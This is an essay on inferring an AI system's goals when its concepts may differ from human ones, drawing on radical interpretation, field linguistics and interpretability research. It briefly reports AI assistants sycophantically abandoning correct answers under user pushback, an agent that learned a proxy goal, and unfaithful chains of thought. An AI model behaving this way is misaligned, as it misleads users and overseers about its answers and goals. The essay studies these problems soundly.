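# Inferring an AI system's goals when its concepts may not match ours

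## What it means to infer a goal, and why shared concepts matter

Inferring an AI system's goals means working out, from evidence about the system, which outcomes it steers towards. People do this with one another constantly, mostly without noticing, because they have similar bodies and ways of life and roughly agree about what sorts of things there are. An AI system may share much less with people. It forms its own ways of grouping things during training, and these may not match the words people use for what it does. Linguists faced a similar problem when learning languages without an interpreter, as did scholars reading scripts with no living speakers, and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what makes such interpretations correct.

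A table-tidying robot shows the difficulty on a small scale. In *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that views a messy table through a camera and tidies it by moving one object at a time. A neural network gives each image a "tidiness score" between 0 and 1, and the robot searches for moves that raise the score, without being given a picture of the finished table. To train the network, the researchers laid out objects neatly in a simulator, following 413 hand-made patterns, then scattered the objects one by one and saved a picture at each step. They reversed each sequence so that it ran from messy to tidy, and labelled the pictures in order as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

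The network learned to predict how far a picture is through a scattering played in reverse. On ordinary tables, that prediction matches tidiness very well. Volunteers gave higher marks to scenes with higher scores, and the physical robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. The volunteers' marks are the better evidence, because success meant that the network's own score passed 0.85, a threshold the researchers chose to match human judgements. The score is a poorer match for tidiness when tidiness depends on what objects are for. Kee and colleagues concede that the network, which judges only by appearance, often ignores the uses of objects. Another robot project, *Tidy Up the Table* (2023), also uses the word "tidiness" for its learned score, but the score measures a different quantity, because its network learned from pairs of synthetic pictures labelled to show which was tidier.

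Suppose an observer has only watched such a robot on tables where the neat arrangement is also the useful one. "It tidies" fits everything the observer has seen. But it doesn't tell the observer what the robot will do at a workbench in the middle of a repair, where the screws lie in the order in which they came out and gathering them into a neat pile would lose that order.

### Goals, beliefs, concepts

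A *goal* is an outcome a system steers towards across varied circumstances, as distinct from what it believes and what it says it wants. A *belief* is how the system takes the world to be. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines a belief more precisely as any probabilistic statement that follows from the system's internal model of the world, such as that a certain decision has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a certain event. A *concept* is a way of grouping things that a system uses in prediction and choice, whether or not it has a word for it. An *ontology* is the full set of objects, properties and relations a system uses to model the world. As far as its design reveals, the tidying robot's ontology consists of image patches, positions and angles, and does not include repairs.

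These definitions do not require a mind. Interpretationism, a view in philosophy, requires little more even for real beliefs and desires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) says that, on this view, a system has beliefs and desires, roughly, if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. Other philosophers require more, such as an integrated set of goals that the system acquired through learning and uses in practical reasoning, but a system can have a goal in the sense above without meeting these requirements.

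### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Suppose two robots each see a glass near the edge of a table. One thinks the glass has a 0.5 chance of falling and rates the badness of a fall at 2. The other thinks the chance is only 0.1 but rates the badness at 10. If each multiplies the chance by the badness, both get an expected loss of 1, so both will move the glass if the effort counts for less than 1 and leave it otherwise. An observer can't tell the robots apart by watching what they do with that glass. Their behavior can reveal the expected loss, but the observer must already know either a robot's belief or its goal to work out the other.

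Even knowing an AI's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do next. Bellot and colleagues describe an imaginary medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and aims at the best average result. Blood pressure also affects the result. The AI has correctly learned that A works for 40 per cent of its present patients and B for 60. Now its owners want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two different internal models of the disease fit every observation so far. Under one, A would work for 20 per cent of the new patients and B for 80, so the AI would choose B. Under the other, A would work for 80 per cent and B for 40, so it would choose A. We can't tell from its past choices which model it has. In general, past behaviour can rule out some choices in some new settings, and does so more readily when the new conditions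 were already common in the old data. But this result assumes that the AI is competent and that the observer can see the results it is trying to maximise, so prediction is harder for an interpreter who doesn't know the goal.

Speech adds a third unknown, meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a speaker often applies "blue" to things that most people call green, such as emeralds. What she says is consistent with her meaning green by "blue" and having ordinary beliefs about emeralds, but also with her meaning blue and being wrong about emeralds.

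### Karl

*Radical interpretation* is the philosophical term for working out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together, from scratch. In the classic statement, Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the interpreter starts out knowing nothing of what a man called Karl believes, desires or means, but everything about him as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what each particle in his body is doing, his physical history, and what depends causally on what. Given these physical facts, which Lewis labels P, the interpreter must "solve for the rest".

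The rest consists of Karl's beliefs and desires expressed in our words, the same beliefs and desires expressed in his, and the meanings of his sentences, chiefly the conditions under which they are true. Lewis deliberately keeps our wording and Karl's separate, because an interpreter who doesn't yet know what Karl's sentences mean can learn which ones he accepts without learning what he believes.

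Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to ask how, and how far, the physical facts settle the mental ones, not to propose a practical method. He answers that six constraints settle them, all drawn from common sense about persons. One is the principle of charity, under which a good interpretation makes the other person mostly right and mostly rational by our standards. The Rationalization Principle bears most directly on goals. It requires Karl's beliefs and desires together to give him good reasons for what he does, ideally by making his action the one with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible results, weighted by how probable he takes them to be). This constrains beliefs and desires only in combination, so the problem of the glass remains, and the other principles have to narrow down the possible combinations.

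The Triangle Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours. It applies only where our language has a sentence that is true under the same conditions as Karl's. Karl is human, so Lewis had little reason to dwell on cases where no such sentence exists. Those cases deserve more attention when we interpret an AI system.

Davidson's 1973 version of radical interpretation allows the interpreter to use only the speaker's behaviour as evidence, and nothing about the inside of the speaker's head. He took a broad view of behaviour, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that his interpreter may identify which sentences a speaker holds true, without yet knowing what they mean. Lewis treated Davidson's problem as part of his own and doubted that it could stand alone. He thought it put too much weight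 on language as the way people show their beliefs, and that it might have many solutions even if the full problem has something close to a single one. These doubts are reasons for caution about trying to learn a chatbot's goals by talking to it.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had come to think he had posed the problem in an "unduly individualistic way". Asking about Karl alone would be right if Karl were a unique being. The others of an AI system's kind might be copies of the same model, models with similar training, or language models in general, and it is not obvious which.

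### From Karl to a neural network

Something like the complete physical knowledge imagined in Karl's case is nearly available for a neural network, because researchers can inspect every number in the system and rerun it under altered conditions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore restates the task for machines as working out a system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its surroundings. A propositional attitude is a stance, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence, towards something that can be true or false. *Propositional interpretability* is the project of explaining AI systems in these terms.

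Chalmers's long-range target is *thought logging*, in which one system would take in the computational facts about another and produce a running list of that system's attitudes. He gives a toy log for a chess program with four entries: the goal of winning the game, a judgement with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log would never end, because a system that believes P also believes, in a thin sense, "P or Q" for any Q. A usable log would include only attitudes that are active or important.

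Finding an active concept in an AI system is far from enough to identify its goal. Suppose researchers discover a pattern inside a network that appears whenever earthquakes come up. They still don't know what proposition the system is representing. As Chalmers points out, the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". Even if researchers recover a whole proposition, such as that an earthquake will strike the city, the system might believe it, want it, fear it, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. A relief planner and a saboteur would both have the thought, but they would use it differently. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true, so researchers have to trace what the pattern leads to as well as what sets it off.

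The networks most in question are language models, whose training Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A network consists of simple units in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. In *pretraining*, developers feed the model text, often trillions of words, and the model predicts each next word or piece of a word. After "To be or not to", for example, it should favour "be". An algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, partly through *reinforcement learning*. In this stage, the model produces outputs, receives positive feedback for desirable ones and negative feedback for the rest, and shifts towards whatever earned the reward. *International AI Safety Report 2026*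 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from rewards based on automatic checks, which suit mathematics and programming. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or step, and theorists use it as a formal stand-in for a goal.

We can't infer a model's goal from its reward alone, because the reward only selects among habits, and a habit aimed at something that happened to accompany the reward will be selected just as well. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to collect a coin but learned to go to a location instead. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake about pretraining, the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model can only predict words because it was pretrained to predict words.

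While a model processes text, its state at one layer and one position in the text is a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Many recent models also write a *chain of thought*, which is intermediate text they produce before answering. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a model solves a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground. The model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean, whereas a model that answered immediately said "sugar cube".

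### What an interpreter has to go on

An interpreter of such a system has three kinds of evidence: what the system does, what it says, and what happens inside it. The first two are hard to separate for a language model, because it does nearly everything by producing text. The same sentence can be treated as an act that has effects or as a report that makes claims. In the method Lewis favoured, the interpreter first treats Karl's speech as more behaviour to explain, and only afterwards asks what the words mean.

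Reports are the easiest evidence to collect because they are already in a human language, but they can be false. Chains of thought can be unreliable too. Millière and Buckner cite findings that a chain's content and logical validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and Chalmers expects chains to leave out attitudes that matter. Researchers can also examine the inside of the system, which Davidson's interpreter could not do. By changing an activation and observing how the output changes, they can test whether the system uses a piece of information or merely contains it. But activations have no labels, so someone has to interpret what a pattern stands for, and will do so in human concepts.

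Those concepts may differ from ours in three ways, some much more serious than others. The mildest is a new word for a familiar concept. If the robot's internal code for a tidy table were "state 7", and that code covered exactly the tables we call tidy, we would only need to translate the label.

A concept that partly overlaps one of ours is more misleading. "Close to a neat-looking pattern" includes most tidy tables and some useless ones, but excludes the workbench with its row of screws. English can describe this grouping in a clause, but an interpreter who looks for the nearest single word will write "tidy", and ordinary cases will seem to confirm it. A false entry in a goal log could therefore survive a lot of checking.

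There are also concepts we cannot express at all, because no sentence of ours, however long, has the right truth conditions. Chalmers allows for these and suggests that a log might need new notation to capture them, perhaps imperfectly. An interpreter might predict the system's behavior well and still be unable to write down its goals. We need experiments to find out how common either kind of misfit is in present AI systems. From the outside, a misfit can be hard to tell from plain error, as with the woman and her emeralds.

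Linguists and decipherers have faced similar problems with other humans, who at least eat and sleep like their interpreters and fear the same things. Can their methods recover the goals of an AI system whose concepts may differ from ours, and how could we tell if the answer was right?

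## How field linguists learn a language with no shared tongue

Most linguists who study an undescribed language start by using a language they share with its speakers, such as Spanish or Mandarin. A few have no shared language, or refuse to use one, and learn the new language using only that language. This *monolingual method* is the closest working linguists come to the task of interpreting Karl. Unlike Lewis's interpreter, who knew everything that went on in Karl's brain, they know almost nothing about what goes on in the speaker's brain, but they do know that the speaker is human.

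The American linguist Kenneth Pike turned the opening stage of the method into a public performance. He led the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a missionary organisation whose members learn unwritten languages to translate the Bible. In *On Planning for a Monolingual Demonstration* (1996), Pike dates the first performance to 1936, when a student pointed out that his lessons relied on English translations and asked what he would do without them. She spoke Dutch, so he showed her by eliciting Dutch words from her. *Elicitation* is drawing out language or behaviour by presenting chosen situations or questions. Daniel Everett, who studied under Pike and lived for twenty years among the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, later gave similar performances.

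### Twenty minutes with a stranger

*The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork* (Thomas, 2020) describes a performance that Pike recorded at the University of Michigan in 1977. A table holds rocks, sticks, fruit, a basket, a toy alligator and leaves of different sizes, with whiteboards behind it. Pike doesn't know which language he is about to hear. He greets the speaker in Mixtec, a Mexican language the speaker doesn't know, so that they can exchange pleasantries without sharing any words. The speaker replies in his own language. Pike repeats the reply, writes it on the board in phonetic symbols and puts "Hi" next to it.

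He then holds up an object and asks, presumably, for its name. He repeats the answer and writes it down beside the object's English name. After a second object he stops speaking Mixtec and just holds things up with an expectant gesture. He moves on from names to colours and numbers, then to nouns with an owner or an adjective, and then to actions, which he mimes to get sentences such as "The stick falls" and "I hit you". Language Log's *Language learning in the field* (2016) explains that along the way he looks into how the language forms plurals and whether adjectives change to match their nouns, while leaving open that the language may not have quite these categories.

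Suppose a speaker calls one leaf *tamo* and two leaves *tamo rin*. *Rin* might mean "two", but it might also mark the plural or mean "side by side". The linguist holds up three leaves, and if the speaker still says *rin*, it doesn't mean "two". The linguist then holds the leaves far apart to test "side by side", and holds up stones to see whether *rin* goes only with leaves. Finally, the linguist tries a phrase nobody has yet said, the word for "stone" followed by *rin*, and watches whether the speaker repeats it contentedly or says something else.

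One of Pike's real guesses went wrong in a way that rearranging leaves would not have exposed. From a woman's first three words, he concluded that she spoke a tone language, in which pitch distinguishes one word from another, but after that he could find no pattern in the pitch. While he was explaining the language's structure to the audience, she told his wife that she had used three languages. She had answered his greeting in Mandarin, named household things in her home language, and named market goods in a trade language. Pike had been testing guesses about sounds and had never thought to test whether all her answers were in the same language.

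In the 1977 recording, Pike stops after twenty minutes and explains his provisional analysis to the audience. Then he invites the speaker to switch to English, and they check each gloss on the board together. The language turns out to be Javanese. The English check is important because it tests Pike's guesses in a language both men know. Everett, in recorded sessions with speakers of Nepali and Hmong, works more slowly, keeps to Pirahã throughout and leaves out the systematic check, so his audience sees plausible glosses but can't tell how many are right.

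### Why pointing works at all

A person who holds up a rock might be asking about the rock, its greyness, its weight, or the act of holding something up. Quine made this ambiguity famous with "gavagai", a word an imagined speaker says when a rabbit runs past. In practice, learners never consider most of the possibilities.

Psychologists have described two of the habits that help learners work out what a new word means. Under the *whole-object bias*, a learner assumes a new word names the whole object rather than its colour or a part of it. Under *mutual exclusivity*, a learner expects each thing to have only one name, and so assumes a new word probably names something they don't yet have a word for. Markman and Wachtel (1988), in *Children's Use of Mutual Exclusivity to Constrain the Meanings of Words*, showed three-year-olds a familiar object and an unfamiliar one, then asked for one of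 them using a nonsense name. The children usually chose the unfamiliar object. When the experimenters used a new word for something the children could already name, such as a fire engine, the children more often took the word to refer to a part.

These habits can mislead. Pike once held up some sticks, and the speaker answered, "That is something that you kill birds with." Replies like this delayed Pike for an hour. The speaker saw the same objects but thought first of what they were for.

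Repetition also narrows the options. In *cross-situational learning*, the learner keeps track of what was present each time a word came up, rather than settling on a meaning at once. Yu and Smith (2007) tested this with adults in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*. They invented 18 words and paired each with a picture of an unusual object. In the hardest condition, participants saw four pictures and heard four words at a time, with nothing to show which went with which, so every trial allowed 16 pairings. Each word came up six times over 27 trials, which took less than six minutes in total. Participants then picked the picture for each word from a set of four. They averaged nearly ten correct out of 18, compared with the four or five expected from guessing. When they had learned from two words and two pictures at a time, they got more than 16.

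That is impressive learning, but Yu and Smith had already narrowed the possible meanings, since every word referred to one of the pictures. Counting which things occur together helps a learner choose between candidate meanings, but it doesn't supply one the learner hasn't thought of.

Everett had this problem with Pirahã. He tried many times to elicit the words for "right hand" and "left hand" but failed. Then, on a walk in the jungle, he overheard one man tell another to "turn upriver", although there was no river nearby. Pirahã speakers give directions relative to the river, not the body. More pointing at hands would not have helped, because his mistake was looking for a word for "left".

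### What the demonstrations prove, and what the years add

Thomas uses the upriver story to criticize the demonstrations themselves. She argues that they remove the interpreter but are still a form of translation, because the linguist holds up a rock to get the word for "rock". The linguist chooses the concepts from their own language, and the speaker only supplies the words. Demonstrations are therefore good at finding new words for familiar concepts, the mildest mismatch between an interpreter's concepts and a speaker's, but poor at revealing that a concept only partly overlaps ours. Thomas suggests letting the speaker choose which objects go on the table, which might show how the language classifies natural things.

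The demonstrations don't always succeed. A witness quoted by Language Log watched Pike make very little progress in an hour with Kinande, a language of the Congo. Some of what he said about it at the end was quite wrong, and he said he didn't think it was Bantu, which it is. In Australia, a speaker stayed silent for about seven minutes in front of an audience of 1,200. In his village, a man had to find out how he was related to the women before he could properly talk to them. We can't estimate a failure rate from stories like these, but they show that having a fluent speaker and a skilled linguist doesn't guarantee success.

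American linguists have disagreed about the monolingual method for a century. Franz Boas, who set the pattern for American fieldwork, called command of the language indispensable, yet he worked mostly through English and a trade pidgin and never became fluent in any language he studied. His student Edward Sapir made little progress in 1915 with Ishi, apparently the last speaker of Southern Yana, who knew only a little English. Thomas attributes this to Sapir's fixation on working with bilinguals. Sapir did succeed once without translation: he laid out paper clips as a family tree, with one colour for males and another for females, and Ishi supplied the kinship terms.

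Everett (2001), in *Monolingual field research*, argues that linguists should use the monolingual method wherever they can, even when they could work through a shared language. Supporters of the method say that a contact language distorts the data and that every mistake a learner makes invites an informative correction. Everett estimates that the method takes an extra six months or more. Most present-day fieldworkers agree that learning the language helps but don't insist on doing without a shared one. González Pérez (2024), in *Enhancing data collection through linguistic competence in a field language*, supports the method but finds that the literature relies on scattered anecdotes and leaves the claim of unique insight largely unsubstantiated.

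Everett began learning Pirahã by pointing at sticks, leaves and parts of his body, then threw the stick and dropped the leaf to get verbs, and set himself a target of ten words a day, as he told Boing Boing in *The Grammar of Happiness* (2012). But fourteen months of formal work failed to elicit a relative clause (as in "the man who left"), and González Pérez reports that Everett discovered relative clauses only by listening to the Pirahã talk among themselves. The anthropologist William Hanks had a similar experience with the Yucatec words for "this", "that", "here" and "there". In translation they looked like a simple system for marking location, but their daily use depended on what the people talking knew and could perceive.

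Fluency doesn't settle every question of analysis either. Everett later concluded that Pirahã never places one clause inside another. In *Cultural Constraints on Grammar and Cognition in Pirahã* (2005), he attributed this and other gaps to a cultural rule that confines talk to concrete matters within the immediate experience of the people talking. The linguists Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues disputed both the gaps and the explanation. Everett, who had by then worked on the language for more than 28 years, rejected their criticisms as unfounded in *Pirahã culture and grammar* (2009).

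### Asking for judgements instead of translations

A linguist who shares a language with the speaker can ask how to say something. The answer is weak evidence about meaning, for reasons that apply to any interpreter who asks another mind to put its concepts into our words.

Erlewine (2016), in a handout for a course on field methods, gives the example "Mary washed her car", which could mean that Mary washed her own car or her friend Sue's. English uses "her" for both, but Swedish has a different word for each. A Swede asked to translate the sentence therefore has to guess which is meant, and the linguist may never learn that there was a choice. Translation can also hide what kind of word the linguist has found. *Meaning and translation in linguistic fieldwork* (2010) describes research on words for properties in the West Chadic languages of Africa. The translations hid that these words are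 verbs for entering a state, so a word translated as "red" would mean something closer to "become red".

Lisa Matthewson's *On the Methodology of Semantic Fieldwork* (2004) treats translations as clues and speakers' judgements as the evidence. In *Linguistically establishing discourse context* (2013), AnderBois and Henderson describe the basic task. The linguist presents a sentence already known to be grammatical, along with a context, which consists of supposed facts about the world and the conversation so far. The speaker then judges whether the sentence is true in that context, or whether it would be acceptable to say. In *Empirical Evidence in Research on Meaning* (2015), Tonhauser and Matthewson say that a complete piece of data must include the sentence, the context, the speaker's response and some information about the speaker.

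Asking speakers to judge whether a sentence fits a given context works better than asking them to translate it, because they don't have to find an equivalent. The linguist can change one fact in the context, keep the rest the same, and see whether the answer changes. Judgements also show what speakers would *not* say, which recordings of ordinary talk can't show directly.

Fieldworkers need to ask separately whether a sentence is true and whether it is acceptable. Matthewson (2022), in *Semantic fieldwork*, gives an example. Violet has exactly three children. When a colleague asks how many she has, she says, "I have two." Her answer sounds wrong, yet many semanticists hold that it is literally true, since anyone with three children has two. The problem is that it leads the colleague to believe she has only two. An interpreter who recorded only that speakers reject the sentence might conclude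 that "two" means "exactly two", but they may be rejecting it because it breaks a rule of conversation.

Some linguists object to elicitation altogether. Alexandra Aikhenvald argues that artificial questions produce artificial answers, and that linguists should rely on stories and conversation. Matthewson replies with the example of evidentials, which are markers that show how a speaker knows something, for instance by seeing it or by hearsay. To find out whether evidentials can attach to a noun phrase, a linguist who elicits can build such a sentence and ask a speaker about it. One who only listens must wait for an example, and if none turns up, can't tell whether that is an accident. I find Matthewson's reply convincing as far as it goes, but the upriver story shows a limit of elicitation, because Everett could not have asked about a distinction he hadn't imagined. Listening seems better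 for finding hypotheses, and elicitation for testing them.

*Reasoning about equivalence in semantic fieldwork* (2014) points out that when linguists collect judgements, they often expect speakers of different languages to accept the same range of propositions in the same context. This expectation can fail because languages differ in what they make it possible and practical to say. One remedy is to start with non-linguistic materials, such as pictures or objects, instead of sentences. Majid (2012) recommends this in *A guide to stimulus-based elicitation* for mapping a language's own categories. If speakers describe a varied set of these materials, the linguist can see which ones they group under the same word.

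### Number among the Pirahã

Research on Pirahã number tested for a concept without relying on words. Everett initially thought three Pirahã words meant "one", "two" and "many". The psychologist Peter Gordon wanted to know whether people with so few number words could think about larger exact quantities.

In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Gordon describes laying out a row of AA batteries and asking Pirahã participants to lay out the same number. In harder versions, he turned the row, arranged the objects in a cluster, or showed them only briefly. In another task, he dropped nuts into a can, drew them out one at a time, and asked after each whether any were left. Participants did well with up to two or three objects and made more and more errors beyond that. Their average answer stayed close to the right number, but the spread of answers grew as the number did, as it does when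 people estimate. Gordon concluded that without number words, the Pirahã could not represent exact quantities above about three.

Everett agreed that the Pirahã don't count but objected to the materials used in the tests. In the interview *Don't Count on It*, he said that batteries and plastic sticks were not Pirahã objects, and that this invalidated the tests for such a self-sufficient culture. He had also come to think that the supposed word for "one" referred to small size, so that people used it for a baby, and that the supposed word for "two" was for bigger children.

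Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) tested both points in *Number as a Cognitive Technology*. They showed speakers spools of thread and asked how many there were. When the researchers added spools one at a time, the answers fitted the old translations fairly well. When they started with ten and took spools away, speakers used the word translated as "two" for five or six spools and the word translated as "one" for as many as four, so the second word doesn't mean exactly one. The meanings had looked exact only because earlier questions had started with the smallest quantities.

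The researchers then repeated Gordon's matching tasks with 14 participants, using spools and uninflated balloons. This time participants matched a visible row almost perfectly, up to ten objects. They still made errors when the row was turned or hidden, and in the task with the nuts in the can. Frank and colleagues inferred that number words help people keep track of exact quantities across time and space, but that people can recognise exact equality without them.

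Caleb Everett, Daniel's son, and Keren Madora challenged this in *Quantity Recognition Among Speakers of an Anumeric Language* (2012). In another village, they found that people made errors with quantities above three even when the row stayed in view. They suggested that people in the village Frank's team visited had done better because Madora had earlier taught number words there. In *Verbal Interference Suppresses Exact Numerical Representation*, published the same year, Frank and other colleagues gave similar tasks to English speakers while they repeated a stream of speech. Unable to count in words, these people also estimated.

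The evidence that the Pirahã lack words for exact numbers is clearer than the evidence that they lack the concepts, because the two orders of counting show whether a word means "one" or "few". A person can match a visible row by putting one balloon beside each spool without having a concept of exact number. Failing the task with the nuts doesn't show that a person lacks the concept, since the English speakers certainly had it and failed in much the same way. To conclude that a mind lacks a concept, a researcher needs several tasks that make different demands, and a comparison group known to have the concept but unable to use it.

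### The same conditions with an AI system

Field linguists rely on having a body and senses like the speaker's. Pike took it for granted that a stranger would understand his gestures, and told his audience that "mankind is one". A language model has no body. Many models accept images, but a model can receive the same image as a person without seeing the same things in it. The tidying robot looked at the same table as its makers, but scored it by appearance when they cared about use. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which makes them far easier to talk to than a Javanese speaker who knows no English, but also makes it harder to notice when they use familiar words for unfamiliar groupings of things.

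Researchers studying an AI model can partly rely on *joint attention*, in which two people attend to the same thing and know that they do. They can record every word and image the model receives in a session, which no linguist can do for a speaker. But a model has no gaze to follow, so researchers have to change parts of the input one by one to find out which part it responded to.

Developers train chatbots to answer almost anything, which makes them cooperative but can also make them too agreeable. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. This also makes a model less useful for correcting our mistakes. A Pirahã speaker who corrects a learner's sentence is an authority on Pirahã, but a model that approves our description of its goal may only be agreeing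 with us, and nobody has shown that it reliably knows what it is steering towards. Linguists already avoid asking a speaker "Is this word plural?" and instead find out whether the speaker will use it for several things. Similarly, presenting an AI system with situations in which different goals call for different choices would be better than asking it "What is your goal?"

That sort of testing is far easier with an AI system than with a person. A person remembers the last question, gets tired, and may have picked up number words from a visitor years before. Researchers who hold a model's weights can restore it to the same state before each question, change one detail and ask again, thousands of times. They can show the spools in ascending order to one copy and in descending order to another, and neither copy's answer will be affected by what the other was shown. By contrast, St'át'imcets,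 one of the Canadian languages that Matthewson studies, had about 98 fluent speakers in 2018, and she does most of her work on it with a handful of them. But questioning a thousand copies of one model is more like questioning one speaker a thousand times than questioning a thousand speakers, so it can show that an answer is stable but not whether other models share the concept behind it.

Gordon had to infer from people's answers whether they were keeping an exact count of the nuts in the can. With a neural network, researchers could also record the activations as each nut comes out, search for a pattern that tracks the exact number, and alter that pattern to see whether the answer changes. They would still have to work out whether the pattern represented the number of nuts or something that varied with it, such as how full the can looked.

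## How the principle of charity fixes an interpretation

When Pike held up a stick, he assumed that the speaker could see it, knew what it was and would name it correctly. A learner who treated every answer as a possible lie or mistake would never learn a word. The principle of charity generalises this assumption, and philosophers have used it to explain how an interpreter works out what people mean, believe and want from what they say and do.

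The philosopher Neil Wilson introduced the principle in 1959 to settle what a name refers to. He imagined a man called Charles who says five things about "Caesar", among them that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and was married to Boadicea. If the name refers to Julius Caesar, four of the five are true. If it refers to Prasutagus, who was Boadicea's husband, only the claim about the marriage is. Wilson's rule was to choose the individual who makes the largest number of Charles's statements true, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

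Quine applied a similar idea to translation in *Word and Object* (1960). Some anthropologists had reported peoples who accept contradictions, such as "p and not p". Quine pointed out that such reports rest on translation. If speakers accept a compound sentence while rejecting one of its parts, the word joining them probably doesn't mean "and". His maxim was that beyond a certain point, another person's silliness is less likely than a bad translation. He thought the same about people who share our language. We normally assume that a neighbour's words mean what they would mean if we said them, but not when that makes the neighbour sound absurd. In a passage quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, Quine wrote that "the problem at home differs none from radical translation", except that at home we choose to suspend the usual reading.

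Davidson extended charity from logic and obvious truths to a speaker's beliefs in general. In *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Jackman (2003) defends a version of Wilson's rule, which he treats as significantly different from the principles Quine and Davidson developed from it. Wilson was choosing the reference of one name in a language he already understood, whereas Davidson needed charity for an interpreter who starts without knowing the language.

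### Davidson's method

Davidson wanted a theory that would let an interpreter work out the conditions under which any sentence of a language is true. He took the theory's form from the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of German written in English should imply, for example, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Since German has infinitely many sentences, the interpreter can't list them all and needs a finite set of rules about words and ways of combining them.

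The interpreter's evidence is which sentences people hold true, and when. In Davidson's example, a German speaker called Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. The interpreter collects many such observations and finds that German speakers mostly hold the sentence true when it is raining near them and not otherwise. The interpreter then applies the principle of charity by assuming that the speakers are mostly right about the weather, and concludes that "Es regnet" is true when it is raining near the speaker.

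Davidson recommended starting with logic, by looking for words that work like "not", "and" and "every". The interpreter then turns to sentences like "Es regnet", which people accept or reject as their surroundings change. Sentences that people disagree about, or accept regardless of their surroundings, come last because interpreting them depends on words the interpreter has met elsewhere.

A rule about one sentence can be accurate without telling an interpreter what the sentence means. For example, the rule that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green is accurate, because both sentences are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Davidson excludes such rules by requiring an interpretation to fit the rest of the language. An interpreter who took "Schnee" to refer to grass would soon go wrong, because Kurt, a German speaker, accepts "Das ist Schnee" in front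 of snow and rejects it on a lawn.

The interpreter can't find out what Kurt believes before working out what he means. As with the woman who called emeralds "blue", which sentences he holds true depends on both his beliefs and what he means by his words, and the interpreter observes only the combined result. Charity lets the interpreter provisionally assume what Kurt believes and work out his meanings from that. The interpreter then uses these rough meanings to revise some of the assumed beliefs, and adjusts the meanings again, until further changes stop improving the fit.

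An interpreter learns to recognise mistakes through these revisions. In an essay in Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a learner says "That's a cow" in front of a bull. She may be misapplying the concept of a cow, or correctly applying a concept that covers both animals. Davidson says the interpreter cannot tell which from her use of that one sentence. But if she also accepts "That's an udder" in front of cows and usually not in front of bulls, the interpreter can ask whether she treats the udder as evidence that the animal is a cow. He thinks the distinction becomes fully clear only when she can explain her errors, for example by saying that something looked like an oasis but was a mirage.

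### From beliefs to wants

Kurt may hold "Es regnet" true whether the rain pleases or dismays him, so a theory built on what he holds true leaves out his goals. From 1980, Davidson worked on what he called a unified theory of thought, meaning and action, which starts instead from which of two sentences a person would rather have true.

The mathematics came from decision theory. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey showed how to work out both what a person believes and what they want from their choices between wagers. Suppose Kurt prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. Ramsey first looks for an event that Kurt considers as likely as not. He can identify one by checking that Kurt doesn't care whether he gets coffee if it happens and water if it doesn't, or the other way round. If Kurt is also indifferent between that wager and a guaranteed cup of tea, then tea is halfway between water and coffee on his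 scale of value. Once Ramsey knows these values, he can use other wagers to work out Kurt's beliefs. For example, if Kurt is indifferent between tea and a wager that gives him coffee if it rains and water if it doesn't, he gives rain a chance of one half.

An interpreter can only offer Kurt that wager in words he understands, so Ramsey's method assumes that the interpreter already knows what Kurt's words mean. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the wagers and had agents rank propositions by how much they would like each to be true. Davidson kept Jeffrey's structure but replaced the propositions with sentences whose meaning the interpreter doesn't yet know.

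Preferences can contain information about beliefs. We assign the value 0 to a sentence that is bound to be true, such as "It's raining or it isn't". Its value must equal the average of the values of rain and no rain, weighted by how likely Kurt thinks each is. If his other preferences put "Es regnet" at +3 and its negation at −1, the probability p that he gives to rain must satisfy 3p − (1 − p) = 0, so p is 1/4.

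Davidson's interpreter therefore works in this order:

1. Find the logical words from patterns in the preferences. Davidson showed that the interpreter needs to identify only one connective, "not both", since it can be used to define "not", "and" and "or".
2. Use Jeffrey's theory to give every sentence a probability and a value.
3. Work out what the sentences mean from the events that raise or lower their probabilities, and from which sentences support which others.
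4. Read off the wants. If a sentence has a high value for Kurt and turns out to mean that the garden is wet, then he wants the garden to be wet.

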